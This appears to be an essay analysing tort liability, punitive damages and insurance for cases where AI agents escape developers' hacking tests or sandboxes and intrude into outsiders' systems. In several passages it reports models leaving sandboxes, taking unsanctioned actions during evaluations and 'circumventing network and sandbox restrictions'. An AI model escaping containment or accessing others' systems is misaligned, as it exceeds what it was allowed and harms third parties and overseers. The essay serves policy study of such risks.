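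The research institute in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966) kept a cattle virus imported from Africa at its laboratory in Pirbright, southern England. In late 1959 or early 1960, the virus allegedly escaped and infected local cattle, so markets at Guildford and Farnham were cancelled, according to Insurance Times' *Many businesses directly affected cannot claim compensation*. Weller & Co., which auctioned cattle at those markets, sued for its lost business.

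The auctioneers lost, although the harm to them was foreseeable. According to the Lloyd's Law Reports summary of *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), the institute owed a duty of care only where there was a risk of direct injury to a person or property, and the auctioneers owned no cattle that could catch the disease. Justice Widgery observed that their argument would also make the institute liable to hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed, because an outbreak affects almost every business in a farming district. He also rejected their claim under *Rylands*, which he limited to the proximate and direct consequences of an escape.

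Farmers did no better after a later outbreak, when the virus allegedly leaked from Pirbright through faulty drains. They could not move their animals, and some animals' health suffered as a result. The farmers sued in negligence, in nuisance and under *Rylands*, according to Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health*. The court struck out their claims, as Mondaq's *Insurance* (2009) reports.

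The accounting firm whose server a laboratory's model entered is like a farmer with infected cattle. Strict liability would probably not help a client that lost a sale because the firm was offline for two days, since that client is like the auctioneers.

### The American tests

American courts developed the idea in *Rylands* into a rule about activities. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" must pay for the resulting harm to people, land or chattels (movable property), even after taking the utmost care. Section 520, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reproduces, lists six factors for identifying such an activity:

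1. whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or chattels
2. whether the harm is likely to be great
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. whether the place is unsuitable for it
6. whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

*Guille v. Swan* (1822) shows how the factors work together. A man landed a hot-air balloon in a New York City vegetable garden, and a crowd rushing to help him trampled the crop. He had not been careless, because nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely, but he still had to pay. Few people flew balloons, a landing in a crowded city could easily have killed someone, and the public gained little from the flight.

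Section 20 of the newer Restatement (Third) requires only that the activity create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Simons (2009) writes in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the drafters deliberately dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor.

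*Spano v. Perini* (1969) helps explain why an activity's value need not matter. Contractors building a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn and wrecked it. New York's highest court held that the garage's owner did not have to prove the contractors were careless. In the court's view, the case was about who should bear the cost of blasting, and those who carry out a useful activity can be made to pay for the damage it does.

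Ryan Calo told Axios that courts will probably reject strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction is therefore more likely to hold in a state that uses the six factors, as California courts generally have, than in one that adopts the shorter test.

Under a separate rule in section 22 of the Restatement (Third), owners and keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for the physical harm the animals cause. A wild animal is one of a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A court applying this rule does not consider whether the owner of a particular tiger could have made it safe.

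In the Restatements' examples, a zoo is strictly liable if an animal gets out and injures a neighbour, but an injured visitor must prove negligence because the visitor came for a benefit. Hugging Face is like the neighbour, while a contractor that a developer pays to test a model is more like the visitor. The harm must also result from what makes the animal dangerous. In another example, an escaped bear falls asleep on a dark road and a careful driver hits it, and the owner is not strictly liable. Similarly, a developer might not be strictly liable for an escaped agent that only put harmless questions to an outside chatbot.

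A court could apply these rules to a model only by analogy, because a model is not an animal. The closest rule may be section 23, which covers an animal whose owner knows, or has reason to know, that it is unusually dangerous for its kind. An outsider would then have to show what the developer knew about the model's tendencies, and OpenAI's records from May and June would be useful evidence of that. The outsider would not have to show that anyone knew about the break-in itself, whereas LASST must show this under California's hacking statute.

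*Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) suggests that courts may be slow to extend these rules. A man attacked by a ram in Washington State refused to accuse its owner of carelessness, and instead asked the court to make all ram owners strictly liable. The court declined, partly because the temper that makes a ram dangerous also makes it useful for breeding. A developer could argue that hacking skill likewise makes a model useful, though an outsider could answer that a tendency to hack strangers does not.

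### Weil's argument for including frontier AI

Weil argues that frontier AI development qualifies as abnormally dangerous because serious risk remains even after a developer takes reasonable care. He points to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent. He adds that developers cannot yet verify whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it has the aims they intended. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggests that courts could apply strict liability to training and deploying unpredictable and uncontrollable systems, or that state legislatures could direct courts to do so.

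The break-in is a weaker example than it seemed when he wrote about it in July, because OpenAI's later account suggests that familiar precautions could have prevented it. His general argument depends on whether models will keep escaping from developers that take every precaution a court would expect, not on that incident.

Some of the fairness reasons that Simons finds in the Restatement (Third) also support strict liability when an AI model escapes. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, so it is fair for each to pay only when careless, but someone using explosives endangers neighbours who pose no comparable risk to them. OpenAI's hacking tests put Hugging Face at risk in the same one-sided way. Strict liability also seems fairer when the person carrying on a risky activity gets most of the benefit. This reason applies less clearly to a hacking test, which helps the developer sell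 its models but can also protect the public.

### Applying the factors to a hacking test and to everyday use

The table applies the six factors to a hacking evaluation run with the filters off, such as ExploitGym, and to a developer's everyday internal use of a model.

| Factor | Hacking test with filters off | Everyday internal use |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, if thousands of agents can reach the internet | Lower for each task, but the tasks are numerous |
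| Great harm likely | Disputed, since past break-ins were limited but hacking skill could do far more damage | Usually not |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful, because many tests could run on a sealed network | More likely, because much of the work needs internet access |
| Not in common usage | Yes, because few organisations run such tests | Disputed, because many companies use AI agents |
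| Unsuitable place | Yes, if the test network has a route to the internet | Probably not |
| Danger outweighs value | Probably not | Probably not |

The level of risk depends on whether a court looks at one run or the whole test. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations sounds low for a single run but high for a test with tens of thousands of agents. Looking at the whole test is better, because that is what the developer decides to carry out.

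A teaching example in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* illustrates what a highly significant risk might be. A farmer burns the straw on his fields, and such fires escape about 10% of the time despite every reasonable precaution. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had left the internet open, so its figure, unlike the farmer's, does not measure the risk that remains after reasonable care.

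The main weakness in the case for treating hacking tests as abnormally dangerous is that care can remove most of the danger if a sealed network would keep nearly all agents in. Everyday use is harder to make safe because a model that installs software or looks up statistics has to connect to other people's computers. The developer must then rely on monitoring, limited permissions and the model's own behaviour, so Weil's argument about the risk that remains despite care is stronger for everyday use.

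Everyday use of AI models may be too common for strict liability to apply, so an injured outsider would describe the activity narrowly, as running unreleased frontier models, which few companies do. *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) supports a narrow description. A pest controller's cyanide gas escaped from a basement and poisoned a woman who worked in a shop in the building. California's Supreme Court held him strictly liable, reasoning that although fumigators might commonly use the gas, few people were fumigators.

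The limit of strict liability to uncommon activities is controversial. Shavell (2018) found that the United States is the only country with this limit, and he considers it a serious mistake because it excludes every common activity, however dangerous. If he is right, the spread of AI agents should not make it harder for outsiders to recover damages.

The suitability of the place adds little for AI. A network with a route to the internet is a less suitable place to test a model than a sealed network, just as a crowded city is a less suitable place to fly a balloon than open countryside. But to decide that a test network was unsuitable, a court would have to examine whether a safer one was practical, as it would in a negligence case. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) makes this criticism of the factor in general.

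Under the shorter test, an outsider must show that the activity is uncommon and that it poses a highly significant risk even when done with care. Hacking tests are uncommon, but they may be fairly safe on a sealed network. Everyday use is harder to make safe but may be too common to qualify. The best candidate for strict liability is therefore the use of an unreleased model that has strong hacking skills and needs the internet to do its work. Few companies have such a model, and those that do cannot seal it off and still use it.

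### The requirement of physical harm

Section 20 covers only "physical harm", which the Restatement (Third) defines as injury to the body or damage to land or tangible property. The older test is similarly limited to harm to people, land and chattels. An outsider whose only loss was the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing its passwords would therefore face much the same objection as in a negligence claim, that the loss is purely economic.

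Hugging Face could cite *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990), in which a railway company claimed the $981,022.75 it had spent cleaning up a chemical spill. The court rejected strict liability for reasons unrelated to the claim being for clean-up costs. Rebuilding a server that an intruder has controlled is a little like decontaminating soil, if the server counts as damaged property. However, soil is tangible, and a court might find that altering code or copying files damages nothing tangible.

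Strict liability under existing law would therefore do little for Hugging Face. The company would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but the published evidence may already show that, and Hugging Face would still have trouble recovering its financial losses. Strict liability would help more if an escaped model shut down hospital equipment and injured patients. Lawmakers who want it to cover ordinary break-ins would have to let victims recover the cost of investigation and repair.

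### Why Judge Posner preferred negligence

The *Indiana Harbor* case began in January 1979, when American Cyanamid sent 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, by rail from Louisiana towards New Jersey. The tank car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes briefly, according to the trial court's decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1987), and the state ordered the railway that ran the yard to decontaminate the site. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable for the cost. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner.

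Posner concluded that a carefully maintained tank car was very unlikely to leak and that somebody's carelessness had caused this spill, so negligence law could deal with such accidents. He thought strict liability was useful when care is futile and the only way to prevent accidents is to move the activity or do less of it. He doubted that moving it would help here, because American railway lines meet in big cities. A detour around Chicago might mean a longer journey on worse track, which could make an accident more likely.

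He also wrote that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities". A court that followed him would therefore consider how the developer ran the model as well as how dangerous the model could be. OpenAI could compare a sealed network to a sound tank car and argue that negligence law is adequate without strict liability.

To prove negligence, Hugging Face would argue that ordinary precautions could have stopped the agents, but to win on strict liability, it would have to argue that serious risk remains even with such precautions. A claimant can plead both, but stronger evidence of carelessness gives a judge less reason to apply strict liability.

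Posner's approach works less well when several companies handled the dangerous thing. Sykes recounts that after the appeal, the railway company asked for judgment on its negligence claim without a trial. The court refused because Cyanamid had some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. A claimant can lose a negligence case because it cannot show which company was at fault, even if one of them must have been.

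An outsider could have the same trouble with Anthropic and Irregular, which say a misunderstanding between them left an internet connection open. Strict liability would let the outsider recover from the developer without settling which company was at fault. Under the Restatement (Second), a defendant remains strictly liable even if a third party's negligent or reckless conduct caused the harm, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016).

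In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) offers a reply to the reasoning in Posner's opinion, though he does not discuss the opinion itself. He argues that liability for negligence only makes developers adopt well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still create a large risk. Strict liability would make the developer pay for escapes anyway, which gives it a reason to look for better methods. Weil also thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field.

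Posner's reasoning is more convincing for containment, because engineers already know how to keep a test network off the internet. No established practice can guarantee how a model will behave, so Weil's reasoning is more convincing there. If a model has to work on the open internet, outsiders' safety depends in large part on its behaviour.

Sykes warns that remaining risk does not by itself show that the injurer should pay. A victim that expects full compensation may take fewer precautions, such as changing where or how it operates. This concern is modest for escaped models because companies have to guard against human hackers anyway, and under the Restatement (Third) a claimant's own carelessness reduces its damages.

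### Whether developers would test less

Strict liability might lead developers to run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, because any escape could leave them owing large damages. These tests reduce risk by showing developers what safeguards a model needs.

Suppose a test is worth $200,000 to the developer and $1 million to everyone else, because other companies learn which weaknesses to fix. Even if the developer takes reasonable care, the test has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm to outsiders, for an expected cost of $500,000. Society therefore gains $700,000 on average from the test. A careful developer would run it under a negligence rule, leaving outsiders to bear the risk, but would cancel it under strict liability because it would expect to lose $300,000.

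Weil accepts that AI development can benefit people other than the developer, but he would reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a $400,000 grant would make the test worth running, and any victims would still receive compensation. This is a good answer in principle, but the government would have to identify the valuable tests and pay for them before developers cut back.

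Strict liability can also lead a developer to improve a test instead of cancelling it. Suppose the developer could spend $100,000 on a new containment method that no court would yet expect it to use, and the method would cut the chance of an escape to 0.1%. The expected liability would fall to $50,000, and the developer would gain $50,000 by running the test, even without a grant.

The effect on testing also depends on what else the rule covers. If developers were strictly liable for harm during tests but not after release, they could save money by releasing models untested. If the rule also covered released models, a test that revealed a dangerous tendency could save the developer from paying for much greater harm later. A rule like the one for animals with known dangerous tendencies would be more likely to discourage testing, because a developer that tested less would know less and might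 avoid liability. Applying the rule to developers that had "reason to know" of a dangerous tendency would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Independent evaluators might have more reason than developers to stop testing, because a small testing company earns a fee and could owe millions for one escape. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making only the developer liable for critical AI accidents, following the model of nuclear power. Extending that rule to ordinary escapes would protect evaluators but give them less reason to be careful. Developers could partly offset the loss of care by setting safety conditions in their contracts, as Anthropic has begun to do.

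### Whether developers would disclose less

Strict liability's effect on disclosure is more worrying, because without disclosure many victims would not know whom to sue, including at least two of those whose systems Anthropic's models entered.

Suppose an intrusion causes $1 million of damage that the law compensates. If the developer says nothing, the victim has a 5% chance of tracing the intrusion to the developer. A victim that sues wins 30% of the time under negligence and every time under strict liability.

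| Rule | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Saving from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $300,000 | $15,000 | $285,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |

Strict liability more than triples what the developer saves by staying silent. It also makes the developer less willing to search old records. The figures leave out the damage to the company's reputation if an employee later reveals the secret. That risk may deter concealment more than any lawsuit.

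Weil concedes that strong liability could lead companies to eliminate "warning shots", small failures that reveal a larger danger, without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a developer might train its models not to attack websites in ways that victims notice, but leave the underlying tendency in place.

### Limiting the rule and protecting disclosure

Strict liability could apply only to poorly contained tests. If judges had to decide case by case what "poorly contained" meant, the rule would differ little from negligence. Lawmakers could instead set fixed conditions, such as no route to the internet, an outside inspection before the test, and a system that stops the run when an agent tries to connect. A developer that met the conditions would be liable only if it was careless, while one that did not would be liable for any harm from an escape.

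This would encourage developers to keep testing and to do it safely. But if an agent escaped from a network that met every condition and entered an outsider's computers, the outsider would bear the loss. Weil wants developers to pay for exactly this remaining risk. Such escapes should be rare if the conditions are good, though, so accepting these losses seems reasonable in exchange for more testing. Everyday use that needs the internet could not meet the same conditions, so lawmakers would have to decide separately whether to make developers strictly liable for it.

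Lawmakers could also protect voluntary disclosure by reducing penalties for developers that report incidents, while preserving victims' right to compensation. This would be better than keeping the reports out of court, because a victim may have no other evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its civil penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them within 21 days, fix them and meet other conditions. People injured by the pollution can still sue. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have lost the benefit for the Medicare intrusion, because it told the Medicare agency 29 days after recording the intrusion.

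A reduced penalty encourages disclosure only if the full penalty for silence is large. In the strict liability example, a developer with a 5% chance of being caught would save money by staying silent unless the penalty was at least $19 million, on top of the $1 million in damages. If outside auditors or protected whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of $1 million would be enough.

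## Harm too large for the developer to pay

Strict liability would make a developer pay even for escapes that reasonable care could not prevent, but a court cannot collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The term usually describes an uninsured driver or a tiny company, but a developer worth a trillion dollars could be judgment-proof too if its escaped model shut down power grids across a continent.

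### Why liability deters less as the harm grows

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans a series of tests with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million. The developer can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected payment is only $10 million. Outsiders bear the other $40 million, and after a catastrophe they would recover at most 20 cents for every dollar they lost.

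Now suppose a $20 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $50 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it. This is true under both negligence and strict liability, because the developer's assets limit what it pays under either rule.

A company's market value also overstates what it could pay. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of its November 2026 share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised another $107.3 billion from the sale and a private placement. Most of the remaining value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which would collapse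 if an Anthropic model caused a catastrophe. A developer that could raise only $240 billion would expect to pay $2.4 million for the risk in the example. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever money was left.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their staff's safety. But damages are supposed to make companies careful when those reasons are not enough.

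### Weil's use of punitive damages

Weil argues that some AI risks are uninsurable because they are too large or too likely to produce many claims at once. To make up the shortfall, he proposes that courts consider adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation in smaller cases, while the developer can still pay. The damages would be scaled to the uninsurable risk that the developer's conduct created.

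Suppose the tests in the example also have a 1% chance of causing a break-in whose victims a court could compensate with ordinary damages. To close the $40 million gap, the court would have to award $4 billion in punitive damages for each such break-in ($40 million ÷ 0.01). The developer would then expect to pay the full $50 million and would buy the $20 million safeguard.

Weil suggests this remedy for cases like the one at Hugging Face, although he accepts that the risk of catastrophe there may have been small because the agents' only goal was to do well on the test. He argues that OpenAI could not guarantee the agents would have such a narrow goal, and that nothing but that goal prevented worse harm once OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and the agents had left the sandbox.

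The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be $400 million instead of $4 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The remedy also works only if smaller incidents happen first and become known. A developer that might owe $4 billion for a break-in would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

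California reserves punitive damages for serious misconduct, so a careful developer would not owe them, even if its tests risked catastrophe. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages for their clients, which suits Weil's purpose because the developer would have to pay them itself.

### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

If the victim of the break-in received $5 million in compensation, a $4 billion punitive award would be 800 times as large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against a driver for the amount his policy covered, which exposed him to paying any judgment above that amount himself. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, reasoning that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation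 would satisfy constitutional due process.

At nine times compensatory damages, the largest punitive award in the example would be $45 million. With a 1% chance of a break-in, this adds only $450,000 to what the developer expects to pay, about 1% of the gap.

Supporters of Weil's remedy could reply that courts should compare the award with the harm the conduct might have caused. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The main opinion took into account the much larger loss the defendant's scheme would have caused if it had succeeded. In the example, there is one catastrophe for every 1,000 compensable break-ins, so the expected catastrophic harm is $5 billion per break-in, which is more than the $4 billion award.

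A court would probably reject this reply. The company in *TXO* was trying to cause the larger loss, whereas a developer does not want a catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance is far from likely. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. *State Farm* allows higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes a small financial loss. That exception might justify a higher ratio against a developer that had ignored repeated escapes, but probably not 800 to 1.

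### How the nuclear industry divides the cost

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065.

The Act places the cost of an accident on the reactor's operator. The operator's insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims can collect without working out whether a faulty valve or a careless engineer was to blame. After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up the defence that they were not at fault.

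Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor (as adjusted for inflation in 2023), with a limit of about $25 million per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors taking part, the insurance and contributions total roughly $15.5 billion, before a possible 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing above the cap, though Congress has committed to considering further compensation.

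After a $10 billion nuclear accident, the operator's insurer would pay the first $500 million. The operators of 95 reactors would split the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, which would take about four years to collect at the annual limit. After a $50 billion accident, victims would receive about 31 cents on the dollar unless Congress provided more.

Operators have never had to make these shared contributions. The largest American test of the system was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area. The Act therefore has a good record of paying moderate claims quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work in a catastrophe.

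### Trout's version for AI

Trout would apply a similar scheme to what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify as a near miss under a definition based on technical failure, despite its modest cost.

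The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, though it could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and spare insurers from covering the same accident under several companies' policies.

Trout would also cap the developer's liability, because he expects premiums to be unaffordable otherwise. He argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence, since bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. Lawmakers would have to set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and require them to carry insurance up to that amount. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks it would mainly lead them to do less.

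Trout published these arguments in 2024, and developers are now much richer. A $200 billion cap is far below the market value of a trillion-dollar company and below the cash Anthropic could raise. A cap that met Trout's condition might be impossible to insure. The catastrophic risk in the example carries $50 million of expected harm, and the table shows what the developer would expect to pay for it under different rules.

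| Rule | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, limited only by its $1 trillion of assets | $10m |
| The same, plus $4 billion in punitive damages for each break-in | $50m |
| The same, but with punitive damages limited to nine times compensation | $10.45m |
| Liability capped at $200 billion | $2m |

Trout has other reasons for wanting compulsory insurance. He worries that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a bill that even an overconfident company has to pay now. Insurers may also help prevent accidents. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect reactors, and the industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how, after safety warnings were ignored, the institute once took them to a utility's board and the government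 regulator, and two senior executives were dismissed as a result.

The nuclear system has the advantage of spreading the cost over dozens of reactors. If five AI developers had to provide a shared fund of $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion after an accident at any one of them. The largest developers could afford this, and sharing the cost would give them a reason to object to a careless competitor's tests. But they would need to let a common inspector examine models they keep secret from one another.

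### When insurance makes accidents less likely

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. To prevent losses, an insurer can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and leave clients to pay part of each loss.

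According to Trout, insurance could improve safety most where companies would otherwise take too little care. Companies may do so because they can't pay the damages, are competing for market share, have overconfident founders or hope for a government bailout. He sees much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and accidents involving a company's products, because market forces already encourage some care there.

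This distinction fits escaped models well. A company whose chatbot deletes customers' files will lose customers, but its commercial products are no worse if its research model attacks a stranger. Customers may still leave if they stop trusting the company, but that puts less pressure on it.

Insurers don't always use their influence well. Critics cite cases in which they underpriced risks to win business, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information to avoid liability. Hiding information would be especially harmful after an escape, when the developer may be the only one who knows what happened.

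Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement covering catastrophic risks at a few major developers. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He does not expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention. The requirement would also bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, although he writes that it did not fund the research.

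### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's IPO filing supports Trout's view that the market will not solve the problem on its own. The company warned that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that its contracts and insurance may be insufficient, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic listed its models' own behaviour as a possible source of liability, separate from misuse by other people.

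Anthropic also disclosed that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company doubted that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", would have enough capacity or expertise to provide cover matching a catastrophic incident.

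In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, the nonprofits seeking to halt frontier development cite the statement about insurers' capacity. The statement is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic gave no probability, and companies selling shares have good reason to list every serious risk because investors may sue over one they left out. The disclosure about sandboxes would be more useful to an outsider in a later negligence case. After telling investors that models get around such restrictions, Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a model doing so. But the disclosure does not show what the company knew before its models' intrusions earlier in the year.

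### Whether current policies cover a developer's own tests

An outsider may be able to claim on its own insurance first. *When AI Goes Rogue: Will Insurance Respond?* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or an AI model. The policy may pay to investigate the incident and restore data, and may cover lost business. For the accounting firm with the $60,000 bill, claiming on such a policy could be much quicker than suing the laboratory.

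An insurer that pays such a claim can usually take over its client's right to sue. If Hugging Face had a policy that paid for its cleanup, the insurer might sue even if Hugging Face did not want to. The insurer's claim would be no stronger than Hugging Face's, so the rules on pure economic loss would still apply.

The developer's own insurance is less certain to pay. Stewarts notes that a developer's cyber policy will not automatically cover its liability for attacks on others. The policy may do so if it includes "system failure" and the incident fits the definition, but that is hard to show when the agent acted outside the developer's systems. A sandbox failure seems more likely to fit than a model's misuse of access it was meant to have.

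Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's professional work, generally requires a wrongful act by the developer. An outsider suing for negligence would allege one, but a claim based on strict liability might not. Such policies also tend to cover work for clients, so they suit a testing contractor like Irregular better than a laboratory that runs its own tests.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which under standard wording does not include electronic data. It would therefore be more likely to pay if an escaped model injured hospital patients than if it copied files. Insurers may also refuse to pay for harm that the client "expected or intended", and National Law Review's *Rogue AI* anticipates disputes over this. California law also bars insurance for a client's wilful acts. Evidence that managers knew about an intrusion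 and let it continue would help an outsider win under section 502, but it might also let the insurer refuse to pay.

New exclusions make insurance cover less likely. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for any "use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. That wording would plainly include a test of an unreleased model.

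Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but these have gaps too. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a policy would not cover a research model that the developer had never listed, and it might not cover a listed model that attacked an outsider, since that may fall outside the declared purpose. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* says it is far from clear whether existing policy wording covers an agent's autonomous act. No court is known to have decided that question for a model that escaped a developer's own test.

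The available insurance cover is also small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that in October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover claims itself. The $300 million might pay for many ordinary break-ins, but it is 0.006% of the $5 trillion in the example.

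Insurers have reason to be cautious, because insurance works best when clients suffer losses at different times, and one flawed model could harm thousands of companies in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

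### Requiring insurance before release

Weil wants lawmakers to require liability insurance from internal deployment onward, and perhaps earlier. Most AI regulation applies only once a developer releases a model. An insurance requirement that began at release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

An insurance requirement that begins at internal deployment may start too late. Developers often test a model before using it for their own work, and the agent that California says escaped on 20 September was in a training run. Lawmakers could instead require insurance before a developer first gives a highly capable model tools and a possible route to other people's computers. This rule would cover risky training and testing but exclude models that only answer questions on an isolated machine.

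The shortage of cover is a more serious obstacle. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Developers might have to stop work if lawmakers immediately required $10 billion of outside insurance, and letting them insure themselves instead would add no money for victims. Lawmakers could more realistically start the requirement near the amount insurers now offer and raise it over time.

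For a trillion-dollar developer, $10 billion of insurance would add only 1% to what victims could collect. The main benefit would be having an outside insurer examine the test and price its risk. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often simulate an AI system's errors before covering it, which amounts to an audit. But if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the insurer's expected loss on a $10 billion policy is only $100,000. That alone would not justify an expensive inspection, although insurers also charge extra when they cannot estimate a risk well.

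Trout envisages the government covering risks that nobody else can insure. If the government charged the developer $40 million to cover the unpaid part of the risk in the example, the developer would again have a reason to buy the $20 million safeguard. The ratio in *State Farm* would not limit the charge, because the charge would not be a punishment. The government would be as uncertain about probabilities as a jury, but it could send inspectors before anything went wrong. Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop. A free one would remove whatever incentive developers have to avoid the largest losses.

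Smaller insurance requirements would make more sense for testing contractors, which may be unable to pay for the harm from even an ordinary break-in. In the earlier payroll company example, a $3 million policy would have covered the insolvent contractor's entire share of the damages. Lawmakers would need to specify that the policy covers intrusions by the model under test, since ordinary policies may not cover them.
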